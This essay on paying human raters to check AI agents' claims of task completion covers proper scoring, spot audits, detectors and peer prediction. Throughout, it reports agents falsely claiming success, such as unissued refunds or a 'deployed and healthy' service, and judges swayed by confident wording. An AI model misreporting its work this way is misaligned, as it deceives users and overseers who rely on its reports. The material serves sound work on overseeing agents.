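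A pay rule can be proper without asking raters to state a probability. *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) proposed a simpler version for crowd work, with an "I'm not sure" button. The employer chooses a confidence threshold, *T*, below which it would rather have no answer. Pay depends only on the gold items. It starts at a fixed amount, and each right answer multiplies it by 1/*T*. Skipping a gold item leaves it unchanged, while a single wrong answer reduces it to zero (or to the employer's guaranteed minimum).

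In Shah and Zhou's example, *T* is one half and there are three gold items. The reward starts at 10 cents and doubles with each right answer, so a worker who gets all three right earns 80 cents.

If a worker has probability *p* of being right, answering multiplies their expected pay by *p*/*T*, while skipping leaves it unchanged. Answering is therefore worthwhile only if *p* is above the threshold *T*. A threshold of one half would be useless for agent runs, because a rater who must either approve or reject always has at least a 50% chance of being right and would never gain by skipping.

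Suppose instead that *T* is 80% and a perfect score on three gold items pays $1. The reward starts at 51.2 cents, and each right answer raises it by 25%. A rater is 95% sure about the first run, 90% sure about the second and 60% sure about the third.

| What the rater does | Pay if the answers are right | Chance that they are | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers all three | $1.00 | 51.3% | 51.3 cents |
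| Answers the first two | 80 cents | 85.5% | 68.4 cents |
| Answers only the first | 64 cents | 95% | 60.8 cents |
| Skips all three | 51.2 cents | 100% | 51.2 cents |

The best plan is to skip the third run, as the employer wanted. The rater doesn't know which runs are gold, but this doesn't change the calculation as long as every run is equally likely to be gold.

#### Why one wrong answer costs everything

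Shah and Zhou prove that an employer must take away the whole reward for one mistake if it wants to meet two conditions. The first is that workers earn the most by answering when their confidence is above the threshold and skipping when it is below. The second, which Shah and Zhou call "no free lunch", is that someone who gets every attempted gold question wrong receives only the minimum payment.

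The proof starts with a worker whose confidence in an item is exactly *T*. That worker should gain nothing by either answering or skipping, so whatever happened on the other items,

*T* × (pay if right) + (1 − *T*) × (pay if wrong) = pay if skipped.

Suppose the minimum payment is zero and a worker gets one gold item wrong and skips the rest. By the second condition, the pay is zero. Now suppose the worker had also answered one of the skipped items. The right-hand side of the equation is still zero, and pay can't be negative, so the worker must get zero whether the extra answer is right or wrong. Repeating this for the other items shows that one wrong answer always reduces the pay to zero. Because a wrong answer pays zero, the equation also requires a right answer to pay 1/*T* times as much as a skip.

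An employer willing to give up the second condition could use a gentler rule. It could pay a fixed sum for each correct gold answer, *T* times that sum for each skip and nothing for a mistake, then add up the payments. Workers would still do best by skipping when their confidence is below *T*. But someone who guessed at random between two options would earn half the maximum on average, however many gold items there were. Under Double or Nothing, that person would average an eighth of the maximum with three gold items and about a thousandth with ten.

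Double or Nothing deals well with a rater who approves everything, because their bonus is zero if the gold items include one false claim. A bonus that added up the results for each item would still pay them half the maximum if half the gold items were false claims.

Under this strict rule, even a careful rater with a 95% chance of answering each of 20 gold items correctly has only a 36% chance of getting any bonus. Shah and Zhou argue that workers can ignore such risks because they do many tiny jobs and the luck evens out. For that to happen, an employer would do better to pay small bonuses on short batches, each with a few gold items, than to pay one large bonus a month.

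The employer must also pay something to a rater who skips every item. Otherwise, Shah and Zhou show, a rater with no good answers would do better to guess. In the three-item example, skipping everything earns 51.2 cents, but with ten gold items and the same maximum payment it would earn about 11 cents.

#### The threshold and the base rate

For agent runs, the threshold has to reflect how rare false claims are. If 7% of claims are false, a rater can be 93% confident that the next one is true without reading anything. At a threshold of 80%, approving it unread looks like an honest, confident answer, so the threshold would have to be above 93% to give raters a reason to skip runs they haven't read.

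Planted errors change the calculation for a rater who thinks it through. Only gold items affect the bonus, so what matters is how likely a claim is to be true on a gold item. When half the gold claims are false, this chance is 50%, and the rater should skip any run they haven't read. But many raters would probably rely on their general experience, in which agents are nearly always right. Shah and Zhou avoid the problem by assuming that the gold items are a random sample of the work. That assumption doesn't hold when an employer plants errors, so the employer should tell raters that false claims are much more common among the gold items.

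#### Several levels of confidence

Shah and Zhou also designed a version with more than one level of confidence, as in the programming study. In one of their experiments, workers decided whether a photograph showed the Golden Gate Bridge. An "absolutely sure" answer multiplied the reward by 1.5 if it was right and by zero if it was wrong, while a "moderately sure" answer multiplied it by 1.4 or 0.5. If Wen and colleagues had used these scores for a single program and kept the top payment at $9, the two rules would have compared like this:

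| Verdict | Pay in the programming study | Pay with Shah and Zhou's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Right, highest confidence | $9 | $9.00 |
| Right, lower confidence | $4 | $8.40 |
| Unsure | $2 | $6.00 |
| Wrong, lower confidence | $2 | $3.00 |
| Wrong, highest confidence | $1 | $0 |
| Highest confidence pays best above | 1 chance in 6 | 5 chances in 6 |

Under the second rule, raters should say they are unsure when their confidence is below about 56%, choose the lower level between 56% and 83%, and claim certainty only above 83%.

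But the second rule doesn't give raters a stronger reason to check the program. Suppose that careful testing would raise a rater's chance of being right from 50% to 95%. Under the original rule, expected pay would rise from $5.00 to $8.60, a gain of $3.60. Under the second, it would rise from $6.00 to $8.55, a gain of only $2.55, because the rater already earns $6.00 for admitting ignorance. A rule can lead raters to report their confidence more honestly while making it less profitable for them to find out the truth. So it would be wrong to blame the misses in the programming study on its rule not being proper.

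### The Mechanical Turk experiments

Shah and Zhou tried their rules on nine jobs on Mechanical Turk, including naming dog breeds, identifying flags and transcribing car number plates, for a total of 945 completed jobs. For each job, 35 workers got a fixed sum for each gold question they answered correctly and could not skip any. Another 35 had an "I'm not sure" button and were paid under Double or Nothing, and a third group of 35 also chose a confidence level.

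Workers who could skip made far fewer mistakes on the questions they answered, and the total cost was usually the same or lower. The lower error rate isn't surprising, because people who skip the hardest questions will do better on the rest even without learning anything or trying harder. A more useful comparison takes a majority vote on every question, including the hard ones. Shah and Zhou did this for the five multiple-choice jobs, with 3 to 11 workers per question. In most cases the final answers had fewer errors with the skip option, often half as many or fewer. Removing the guesses seems to have let the workers who knew the answer decide the vote.

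Workers paid a fixed sum per answer had no "I'm not sure" button, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the pay from that of the button. The button might have worked just as well with ordinary pay. Shah and Zhou call the results preliminary and doubt that workers fully understood the rules after such a short time. They don't expect moderate changes to the amounts to alter the results much, which suggests that the button and the general warning against guessing accounted for most of the effect.

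A skip is valuable to an employer checking agent runs if somebody else then looks at the run. Shah and Zhou suggest sending questions that many workers skip to an expert. This could be a cheap way to find the false claims that confuse workers, as long as the workers notice they are confused.

### Raters who are sure and wrong

Double or Nothing depends entirely on workers' own estimates of how likely they are to be right. Shah and Zhou assume that workers know how confident they should be, and describe this as an idealisation.

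A rater who finds a false claim convincing may be 95% sure that it is true. With a threshold of 80%, the rater expects answering to raise the bonus by about 19%, so it makes sense to answer. But if only 30% of such verdicts are right, which is about what the raters managed on wrong reading answers in the Chatbot Arena version, answering will cut the average bonus by more than 60%, and the false claim will still get approved.

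In Wen and colleagues' programming task, raters reported 75% confidence on many of the additional misses. Admitting doubt cost them money, so the doubt was probably real. With a threshold of 80%, their best choice would have been "I'm not sure", and a second person could have looked at those programs.

In the reading task, raters approved more wrong answers with 100% confidence after the model's RLHF training. They had no financial reason to overstate their confidence, because a correct verdict paid $3 regardless. An "I'm not sure" button wouldn't have caught these errors, or those of the overconfident programmers in *Looks Fine to Me*.

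Raters like these need a reason to doubt the claim before a better pay rule can affect them. A critic such as CriticGPT might provide one by flagging a suspicious step. The employer could also hide the agent's closing message, which says the refund went through, until the rater has written down what the record shows. Neither Wen and colleagues nor Shah and Zhou tested this.

Losing the bonus might eventually make overconfident raters more cautious, but it is a poor way to teach them. A rater who loses it learns only that they got at least one gold question wrong, not which one or why. They could respond by reading more carefully or by skipping anything that looks difficult. Immediate feedback of the kind CrowdFlower gave would show the rater which convincing message was false and where the record contradicted it.

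## Spot audits: lessons from peer grading

CrowdFlower could correct its raters immediately because it already knew the right answers. Spot audits cover ordinary work, so someone has to work out the right answers before correcting the raters. Wright and Thornton's *Mechanical TA* (2015) describes a spot-audit system for grading essays, which they built with Kevin Leyton-Brown at the University of British Columbia and used for three years.

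### Three years of student graders

The course, Computers and Society, had about 70 students, who each wrote a 300-word essay each week for 11 weeks. The teaching assistants couldn't mark them all, so students graded each other's work anonymously. From 2012, three students graded each essay, and it received the median grade. Anyone who thought a grade was unfair could appeal to an assistant, but had to explain why in 100 words.

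Students began as "supervised" reviewers. An assistant regraded every essay they reviewed, ignored the grades they had given, and marked their reviews. Once a student's reviews were good enough on average, the student became "independent" and the grades they gave counted. Independent reviewers got full marks for each review unless an assistant checked it. If the assistant found a poor review, they could also mark the student's earlier reviews, and the student might have to return to the supervised group.

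Assistants checked a random sample of essays and every essay graded 80% or higher. Without the second rule, students could have saved themselves work by giving everyone a high grade, and hardly anyone would have appealed. Agent runs have the same problem, because a developer may dispute a rejection but nobody disputes an approval until the passenger notices that the refund is missing.

In 2011, the standard for becoming independent was lenient. Many students met it quickly, but many of them later lost that status after checks and appeals. For 2013, the course added a more detailed marking guide and practice essays with known grades and immediate feedback. Every student was independent by the end of that term, and only one had temporarily lost that status. Exam marks were also higher than in the two earlier years. The grades students gave the practice essays moved closer to the known grades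 by 0.085 points per essay, on a 20-point scale. Wright and Thornton call this an improvement of about 4%, but it is only 0.4% of the scale.

Independent reviewers wrote clearly better reviews than supervised ones. But assistants had promoted them for writing good reviews, so the difference shows that the system sorted students well, not that the audits made anyone more careful. There was also no year without audits to compare with, so the case that audits motivate people has to rest mostly on theory. The three years do show that the system was workable and that checks could reverse a hasty promotion.

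*Mechanical TA 2* (Zarkoob and Leyton-Brown, 2024) reports on four later offerings of the course, with 118 to 194 students each. The assistants checked between 474 and 934 essays per course, at least a fifth of the total. They concentrated on essays with suspiciously high grades, essays whose graders disagreed, and the work of supervised students. The paper notes that neither appeals nor checks on high grades discourage students from giving every essay roughly the average grade. Random checks do if there are enough of them, but they take a lot of the assistants' time, so the new software also estimates how often students take this shortcut from the grades each student gives. Raters of agent runs could take a similar shortcut by approving every run.

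### When checking is worth the effort

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) analyses the rule behind the system. If the employer audits a verdict, the rater earns a reward for agreeing with the auditor; otherwise, the rater gets a constant amount. Raters don't know in advance which verdicts the employer will audit, and their verdicts don't affect the constant, so their incentive to check properly comes only from the possible audit reward.

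Suppose the employer audits a share *a* of verdicts and pays a bonus *B* for each audited verdict that agrees with the auditor's. A proper check costs the rater *c* in time and effort. Let *A*₁ be the chance that a careful verdict agrees with the auditor, and *A*₀ the chance for the best verdict the rater could give without checking. Careful work then brings an average of *aBA*₁ − *c* and the shortcut brings *aBA*₀, so careful work is at least as good if

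*a* × *B* × (*A*₁ − *A*₀) ≥ *c*.

The audit rate times the bonus times the gain in accuracy must be at least the cost of checking. This condition doesn't depend on what other raters do. Gao and colleagues also show that, for all the schemes they examined, adding peer prediction for the unaudited verdicts would require at least as many audits as using spot audits alone.

Suppose that 7% of agents' completion claims are false, a check costs the rater $2, and the employer audits 10% of verdicts. A careful rater catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly rejects 5% of the true ones. Out of 100 claims, this rater gets 5.6 of the 7 false ones and 88.35 of the 93 true ones right, for an accuracy of 93.95%. A rater who approves everything unread scores 93%. Checking raises accuracy by only 0.95 percentage points, so to cover the cost of a check, the bonus would have to be at least $2 ÷ (0.1 × 0.0095),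 or about $2,100 for each audited item.

Nearly all of that money would go to verdicts that the idle rater also gets right. The careful rater's false alarms cancel out most of the gain from catching false claims. If the careful rater wrongly rejected slightly more than 6% of true claims instead of 5%, they would be no more accurate than a rater who blindly approves everything, and no bonus of this kind would make checking worthwhile.

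If accuracy on true claims and accuracy on false claims count equally, the careful rater scores 87.5% (the average of 80% and 95%) and the idle rater scores 50%. Careful work then raises the score by 37.5 points, and a bonus of about $53 is enough. Because false claims are much rarer, equal weighting means paying about $381 for each audited false claim the rater caught and about $29 for each audited true claim the rater approved. A perfect rater would average $53 per audit.

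Gao and colleagues use a different correction, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. For each audited verdict, the rater gains a point for agreeing with the auditor and loses a point if their verdict on some other run matches the auditor's verdict on an unrelated run. A rater who approves everything gains and loses points equally often, and so averages zero.

| How the employer scores audited verdicts | Careful rater | Rater who approves everything | Bonus needed | Average bonus per verdict for the careful rater |
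|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share that are right | 93.95% | 93% | $2,105 | $198 |
| Share that are right, minus chance agreement | 9.8% | 0% | $205 | $2.00 |
| True and false claims count equally | 87.5% | 50% | $53 | $4.67 |

The last column includes the 90% of verdicts that the employer doesn't audit. The chance correction is the cheapest on average, but the careful rater would lose $205 in about one audit in 20. Such a loss may be tolerable when the payments are marks for a course, which cost the university nothing, and Gao and colleagues assume the size of the rewards doesn't matter. Deducting the money from someone's wages would be much harder.

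The required bonus also depends on how well the rater can spot false claims with and without reading the record. If a glance at the closing message caught 30% of false claims with the same 5% false-alarm rate, reading the record would add less, and the equal-weight bonus would have to rise from $53 to $80. If a rater caught only 40% of false claims even after careful reading, the bonus would have to be $114, so the raters who are worst at catching false claims need the largest bonuses.

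Auditing more often lets the employer offer a proportionally smaller bonus. Raising the audit rate from 10% to 25% would cut the bonus from $53 to $21, but the employer would have to pay for two and a half times as many audits. More frequent audits also make the rule more believable. At 10%, a rater sees an audited false claim about once in 143 verdicts, or once every 24 hours of work at ten minutes a run. Nearly one in five 40-hour weeks would include none. Gao and colleagues assume that raters care only about their average pay, but many people would mind if most of the reward for careful work depended on such a rare event.

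Punishing a rater for a single failed audit would be unfair. In the example, careful raters are wrong in 6.05% of their audits and idle ones in 7%, so one wrong verdict is almost no evidence of low effort. The employer can learn more from the type of error, because an idle rater is five times as likely as a careful one to approve a given false claim. The assistants' practice of rechecking a student's earlier reviews makes sense here because it gathers more evidence before anyone decides that the student has been careless.

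### Auditing approvals more than rejections

The employer could also make the chance of an audit depend on the verdict. In *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019) prove something close to the opposite of what seems natural, which is to audit approvals more often because missed false claims end up there.

In their model, an essay is either good or bad, and each student either examines it at a cost *c* or guesses. A student who agrees with the assistant in an audit earns *R*. A student who disagrees earns nothing, and neither does anyone whose grade the assistant doesn't audit. Zarkoob and colleagues look for the rule that requires the least work from assistants while making honest, careful grading each student's best choice, whatever the other students do. Under the best rule, the chance of an audit depends only on the student's own grade:

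- audit rate for "good" grades = (*c*/*R*) ÷ (*P*(bad | bad) − *P*(bad))
- audit rate for "bad" grades = (*c*/*R*) ÷ (*P*(good | good) − *P*(good))

*P*(bad) is the chance that a careful reader finds an essay bad, and *P*(bad | bad) is that chance given that another careful reader has found it bad. The formulas imply that each grade's audit rate is inversely proportional to how common the grade is, so the assistant audits the rarer grade more often.

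In one example, 80% of essays are good, careful readers are right 90% of the time, and *R* is 25 times the cost of grading. With a single audit rate for all grades, assistants must mark half of the essays. With separate rates, they audit about 10% of the "good" grades and 29% of the "bad" ones. If three students grade each essay, the assistants then have to mark only 18% of the essays.

To achieve this, the assistant's grade must sometimes go unused. Suppose two students call an essay good and one calls it bad. When the assistant marks the essay to check the "bad" grade, checking the other two students as well would take no extra marking. But this would raise the audit rate for "good" grades, so someone who calls everything good would earn more. Zarkoob and colleagues prove that checking every student whenever an assistant marks an essay leads to more work overall. The same problem would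 arise when several raters label the same agent run.

In this model, the employer must audit rarer grades more often because raters can earn something only when they are audited. A rater who approves agent runs without reading them would welcome an audit, because the approval is probably right. Auditing few approvals makes this strategy less profitable.

In Mechanical TA, by contrast, independent reviewers got full marks for every unaudited review, so an audit could only cost them marks. The idle rater then hopes to avoid audits, and the conclusion reverses. The earlier example shows why. Let *x* be the audit rate for approvals and *y* the rate for rejections, and suppose raters receive *B* for every verdict unless an audit finds it wrong. Careful work is the best choice if both of these conditions hold:

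- 0.056*x* − 0.0465*y* ≥ *c*/*B*
- 0.8835*y* − 0.014*x* ≥ *c*/*B*

The first condition compares careful work with approving everything. On 5.6% of runs, the careful rater avoids a possible penalty by catching a false claim, and on 4.65% the careful rater risks one by rejecting a true claim. The second compares careful work with rejecting everything in the same way. The fewest audits satisfy both conditions when approvals face about 13 times the audit rate of rejections. If unaudited verdicts earn nothing instead, *x* and *y* simply swap places. With an overall audit rate of 10%, the two arrangements look like this:

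| | Unaudited verdicts earn nothing | Unaudited verdicts earn the full amount |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals audited | 4.4% | 11.0% |
| Rejections audited | 58.8% | 0.8% |
| Amount at stake in each audit | $65 | $345 |

Both amounts are far below $2,100, even though the auditor only has to say whether each verdict was right. An employer who took the audit rates from one column and the pay from the other would lose this advantage. For example, if the employer audited mainly rejections but paid in full for unaudited work, a rater could approve everything and rarely be audited.

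Besides motivating raters, the employer wants to find the false claims they missed, which only audits of approvals can do. If the employer rechecked every rejection, audited 7.5% of approvals and paid nothing for unaudited verdicts, a reward of about $38 for each correct audited verdict would be enough to motivate raters. The auditor would examine about 17% of all runs. This looks like a reasonable compromise, though nobody seems to have tried it with agent runs.

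All these rates depend on the base rate, which Zarkoob and colleagues assume everyone knows. A new version of an agent could change it suddenly. The employer should therefore keep auditing some approvals at random, whatever the formulas recommend, to notice when false claims become more common.

### Using a detector to choose the audits

Some runs are more suspicious than others before a rater sees them. Advani trained simple programs to tell false claims of success from real successes by the words and word pairs in a customer-service run. "Has been" and "successfully" were among the strongest signs. In AppWorld, where agents operate personal apps, similar programs used the sequence of calls to the apps instead. Long series of calls that only looked things up often ended in a false claim.

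The customer-service detector found 72% of the false claims when it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, and half of the flagged runs contained a false claim. The best language-model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, found 13% of them at the same flag rate. Advani reports that at flag rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, the detector found four to eight times as many false claims as the judge for the same amount of human review.

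That comparison isn't quite fair to the judge, because the two were tested on different mixes of runs. The published percentages imply that about 7% of the detector's runs contained false claims, compared with about 45% of the judge's. When 45% of runs contain false claims, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find only 22% of the false claims. If the judge's hit rate and false alarm rate stayed the same on the detector's mix of runs, it would find roughly 16% of the false claims when flagging 10% of runs. The detector would still find more than four times as many.

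The detector may do worse on unfamiliar tasks. In Advani's tests, it scored a random false claim higher than a random true one 94% of the time when the training runs included the same tasks, and 83% when they didn't. Finding 72% of false claims while flagging 10% of all claims fits the first figure better. If the scores follow bell curves, the second figure would mean finding a little under half at the same flag rate. Moving the detector between the airline and the shop lowered the share of pairs it ranked correctly to about 70%. Adding 100 true and 100 false labelled claims from the new domain brought a simple linear version back to 83%, but made a more complex version worse. An employer could get those examples from audits, though if 7% of claims are false, it would take around 1,400 random audits to find 100 false ones.

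Advani's judges were also older models. Yang and colleagues built a detector with GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a coding agent's report with the record of the work. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were right. When the researchers just asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60%. The task and data are different, so these figures don't show how a newer judge would do on Advani's runs, but they make it risky to assume that language models are bad at this in general. With the same error rates and a base rate of 7%, about three-quarters of the new detector's alarms would be right.

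#### What targeted audits do to the bonus

A detector can also lower the required bonus, because it raises the share of false claims among the audited runs. Suppose the employer audits the 5% of runs that Advani's detector ranks as most suspicious, plus a random 5% of the rest. According to Advani's figures, the top 5% includes 51% of all false claims, and 72% of the runs in it contain false claims. The audits would cover about 53% of all false claims but only 6% of true ones. With the same careful rater as before, a simple bonus for being right would have to be about $74 per audited verdict, compared with $2,100 when all audits are random.

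This works only if raters can't tell which runs the detector has flagged. They see the same phrases the detector relies on, and after enough audits they may learn which messages it flags. Only 3.6% of the claims in unflagged runs are false, so a careful rater's false alarms there would outnumber the false claims caught. A rater who recognised these runs would do best to approve them unread, however large the bonus. Paying more for catching false claims than for approving true ones would help here too. Otherwise, raters would check the flagged runs carefully and hardly check the ones the detector misses.

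### When the auditor is wrong

The discussion so far assumes that the auditor's verdict is correct. Gao and colleagues allow for random errors by auditors but assume that auditors aren't biased. However, agents' reports could easily mislead auditors and raters in the same way.

Sometimes an auditor can't determine what happened. Yang and colleagues couldn't classify 56 of their initial 395 disputed claims (14%). The agents had admitted a problem in these cases too, but the records didn't show the state of the work. Selecting disputed claims favors difficult cases, but auditors are likely to see many of them, since disputes are a natural reason to order an audit.

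Other records contain genuine evidence for the wrong conclusion. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The record did contain a healthy result, but it came from an older version, and the new one hadn't started yet. In another case, a plugin passed a test against a simulated client in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging. It hung as soon as the user tried it. An auditor who looked for a successful health check in the first case or a passing test in the second would have found one.

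Even a few errors like this can ruin a bonus based on simple accuracy. Suppose the auditor accepts every true claim but misses some false ones, independently of the rater. When the rater catches a false claim that the auditor misses, the auditor marks the rater wrong, but would give credit to a rater who approved the claim unread. With the numbers from the main example, careful work stops paying once the auditor misses more than about 8.5% of false claims. Beyond that point, a larger bonus strengthens the incentive to approve everything.

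Giving true and false claims equal weight makes the rule much more robust to auditor errors. If the auditor missed 30% of false claims, the necessary bonus would rise only from $53 to about $55. But the rater would still lose money by catching the claims that deceive the auditor. Over time, raters could learn what their auditor accepts as proof. If the auditor takes any passing test as evidence that the software works, raters who want the bonus will do the same.

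Auditors and raters also need to use the same standard of proof. In one report that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent said an installation command had created a file. The command had succeeded and normally creates that file, so the researchers accepted the claim, but their detector flagged it because nobody had confirmed that the file existed. An employer could defend either standard, but a rater who doesn't know which one applies could check everything and still fail an audit.

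For the airline refund, the best audit would ignore the agent's record and check the payment system, which the agent's closing message can't change. When no such source exists, two auditors could examine the run separately, without seeing the rater's verdict. The assistants at British Columbia prepared their practice essays in a similar way. Four of them marked the same 27 essays, met to settle their differences, and threw out any essay they couldn't agree on. The meetings also trained the assistants and exposed ambiguities in the marking guide. An employer could leave unresolved runs out of the bonus calculation and use them to decide what future agents should have to record.

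## Peer prediction: paying raters to agree with one another

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) point out in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* that audits are expensive and that an employer who checked every verdict would be doing all the work itself. They also consider random checks and planted test items very wasteful at the scale needed to motivate people. An employer that asks several people to judge each run already has their verdicts, and peer prediction uses these in place of the truth.

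If two people read the airline's record separately and both report that it shows no refund, there was most likely no refund. A rater who is paid to agree with colleagues and expects them to read the record therefore has a reason to read it too. But raters can also agree without reading anything.

### Paying for agreement alone

The simplest scheme is output agreement, which *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes as scoring people by how often their answers match another person's. *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* mentions the great practical success of the ESP Game, in which players score when they give an image the same label. Matching by luck is hard when any word is allowed. It is easier for raters of agent runs, because they have only two verdicts to choose from and the same one is nearly always right.

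The careful rater from the audit examples catches 80% of false claims and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones. On a queue where 7% of claims are false, two such raters agree on 88.9% of runs, while two raters who approve everything unread agree on all of them. A careful rater approves 89.75% of runs, so a rater who approves everything agrees with a careful colleague slightly more often than another careful rater would. Checking therefore lowers a rater's pay whether or not the colleague checks, and it also takes effort.

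### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh fix this with a correction for chance agreement, which Gao and colleagues later adapted for audits. For each run that two raters share, the score is

score = actual agreement on the shared run − agreement expected from their other verdicts.

This example is adapted from *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016). One rater judges runs A and B, and another judges B, C and D. Both approve B, which earns each of them one point. The first rater rejects A, while the second rejects C and approves D. If the employer compares the first rater's verdict on A with the second's verdicts on C and D, one of the two pairs matches, so the employer subtracts half a point and each rater earns 0.5 points for run B.

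If both raters had approved everything, they would have matched on B and also on every pair of unrelated runs, so the score would be 1 − 1 = 0. Approving 93% of runs at random also earns an average of zero, because those verdicts match no more often on a shared run than on two different ones. To earn anything, raters must agree more on the same run than on unrelated runs, so their verdicts must depend on something about the run. The raters must not know which runs the employer will use for the subtraction, or they could treat those runs differently.

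The two careful raters agree on 88.9% of shared runs. Since each approves 89.75% of runs, they would agree on 81.6% by chance, which leaves an average score of 0.073. In general, the average score of two equally good raters is

2 × base rate × (1 − base rate) × (detection rate − false alarm rate)².

If a check costs the rater $2 and the colleague also checks, a point has to be worth at least $27 to make checking worthwhile. On the telecom queue, where about 0.4% of claims are false, a point would have to be worth more than $400. Dasgupta and Ghosh note that the average payment shrinks towards zero as the items become nearly all alike.

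The average payment in the main example is only $2 a verdict, and a rater can lose money on a particular verdict. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding one point to every payment so that no score is negative. This leaves the incentives unchanged but would raise the average payment to about $29. An idle rater among careful colleagues could also earn more than a careful one by luck. Over 100 verdicts, this would happen about 13% of the time if each comparison uses one pair of unrelated runs and the scores are independent. In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, Shnayder and Parkes treat this variation as a question of fairness as well as incentives.

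Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that full effort and honest reporting form an equilibrium under their rule, meaning that no rater gains by changing strategy alone. They also show that no other equilibrium pays better. The proof assumes that a rater who makes no effort is right half the time, by chance. Such a rater learns nothing about the run and so has no information to use in coordinating with other raters.

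#### More than two verdicts

Some employers might prefer a scale such as "complete", "mostly complete" and "incomplete". The rule can then reward raters for ignoring part of the scale. Suppose that two honest raters give these pairs of verdicts:

| | Complete | Mostly complete | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Complete** | 22% | 15% | 3% |
| **Mostly complete** | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| **Incomplete** | 3% | 5% | 22% |

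The two raters agree on 54% of runs, compared with 34% expected by chance, and earn an average of 0.20. If both report "complete" whenever they think a run is mostly complete, they agree on 84% of runs, compared with 58% by chance, and earn 0.26, so the employer pays more for less informative reports.

Shnayder and colleagues found that this problem would be common in practice. They examined 325,523 assessments in which students in online courses graded each other's work on 104 questions. The condition that makes honest reporting the best-paid strategy under the original rule held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none of those with more than three.

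Their solution, called correlated agreement, gives a point for any pair of verdicts that occurs together more often than chance predicts. In the table, "complete" and "mostly complete" would count as a match, and honest raters would earn 0.26. Raters who merged the two grades would earn the same amount. Shnayder and colleagues prove that no strategy beats honest reporting under this rule, and that a rater whose verdicts ignore what they saw always averages zero. Like the earlier proof, this one assumes that a rater who makes no effort sees nothing.

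### Copying the agent's tone

Raters can agree without checking an agent's work, because they all see its closing message. Suppose 70% of the messages sound confident and the rest sound doubtful. Raters who approve the confident ones and reject the others always agree. Two unrelated verdicts would match 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so these raters earn 1 − 0.58 = 0.42 per shared run.

Now suppose that careful raters also approve 70% of runs, but agree only 85% of the time because the records are long and some are ambiguous. They earn 0.85 − 0.58 = 0.27, so copying the claim pays more than checking it, even ignoring the effort of checking. Subtracting 0.58 doesn't remove this advantage, because the claim's tone varies from run to run. A program given only the verdicts can't distinguish those based on the refund from those based on the word "successfully".

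What one rater should do depends on the others. If careful verdicts match the tone on 75% of runs, the average scores are:

| | The other rater checks | The other rater copies the tone |
|---|---|---|
| Check the record | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Copy the tone | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| Approve everything | 0 | 0 |

Both habits can sustain themselves. In a team of careful raters, checking earns more than copying as long as a check costs the rater less than 0.1 points. In a team of copiers, a rater who starts reading the records earns less. Copying becomes more profitable once about 29% of the team copies the tone, or 14% if a check costs the rater 0.05 points, and careful raters then have a reason to switch.

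The 70% figure is invented, and the advantage of copying depends on it. If the queue contains only confident claims of completion, raters who copy the tone approve everything and earn nothing. Advani's counts for the customer-service agents give a more realistic mix. If we leave out the ambiguous failures and assume that every successful run ended confidently, about 8% of the remaining runs end with an admission of failure, and copiers earn 0.146. Careful raters earn 0.185 if they reject all the admitted failures, catch 80% of the false claims and wrongly reject 5% of the true ones. If they catch only half of the false claims, they earn 0.147, almost the same as the copiers.

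So a team that checks well can earn more than a team of copiers on this queue. But because a lone checker among copiers earns only 0.131, less than the 0.146 they would get by copying, the raters would all have to switch to checking at the same time.

### Do judges follow the closing message?

Nobody seems to have tested whether human raters use the agent's tone to coordinate their ratings when the employer pays them to agree. The best evidence that tone can serve as a shared signal comes from language-model judges. Advani tested five of them on customer-service runs and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

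The highest score for any judge with any prompt was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Advani removed the closing message. When given the whole run, Sonnet scored 0.576. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't solve the problem either.

The judges' mistakes also tended to favor false claims over honest admissions. Advani paired failed runs that claimed success with failed runs that admitted failure. The judges found the false claim more suspicious in only 18% to 30% of these pairs. In a preliminary test, Advani rewrote honest admissions in a confident style, and about 20% to 25% of the judges' verdicts flipped. This is the most direct evidence that the wording itself affected the verdicts.

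Three judge models from different companies favoured confident wording by similar amounts. Copying earns raters money only if they share a weakness like this, because otherwise their errors wouldn't match. People may differ from one another more than these models do, and newer models may be less easily swayed. But the paid raters in the 2024 RLHF study approved most of the wrong answers that came with a convincing argument, so it seems reasonable to expect many people to lean the same way.

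Hiding the closing message would remove the most obvious signal, but perhaps not the only one. In the AppWorld tasks, the judges saw only the sequence of calls to the apps, and they took longer and more complex sequences as a sign of success. Human raters could also base their ratings on the length of a run.

### Why no peer scheme can rule this out

Gao and colleagues show in their 2016 paper that the problem affects far more than one scoring rule. In their model, a rater can spend effort to learn something useful about an item, or take a free signal that the employer doesn't care about. For an essay, the free signal might be its length or grammar. They assume that everyone sees the same free signal and that it reveals nothing about quality, though they say the results extend to free signals that are less reliable and more relevant.

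Their result covers every peer-prediction scheme that works with any group of three or more raters and doesn't require the employer to know beforehand how often careful raters give each verdict or how often they agree. For any such scheme, there are situations in which all the raters do better, after subtracting effort from pay, by reporting the free signal than by checking.

The proof starts with a signal that takes no effort to read and varies across the runs in exactly the same pattern as careful verdicts would. Raters who report this signal approve the same proportion of runs, and agree with one another as often, as raters who check carefully. Payment depends only on the reports, so both groups must be paid the same. Checking takes effort and reading the signal doesn't, so every rater is better off using the signal. A more sophisticated payment formula can't help, because it would be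 applied to the same data.

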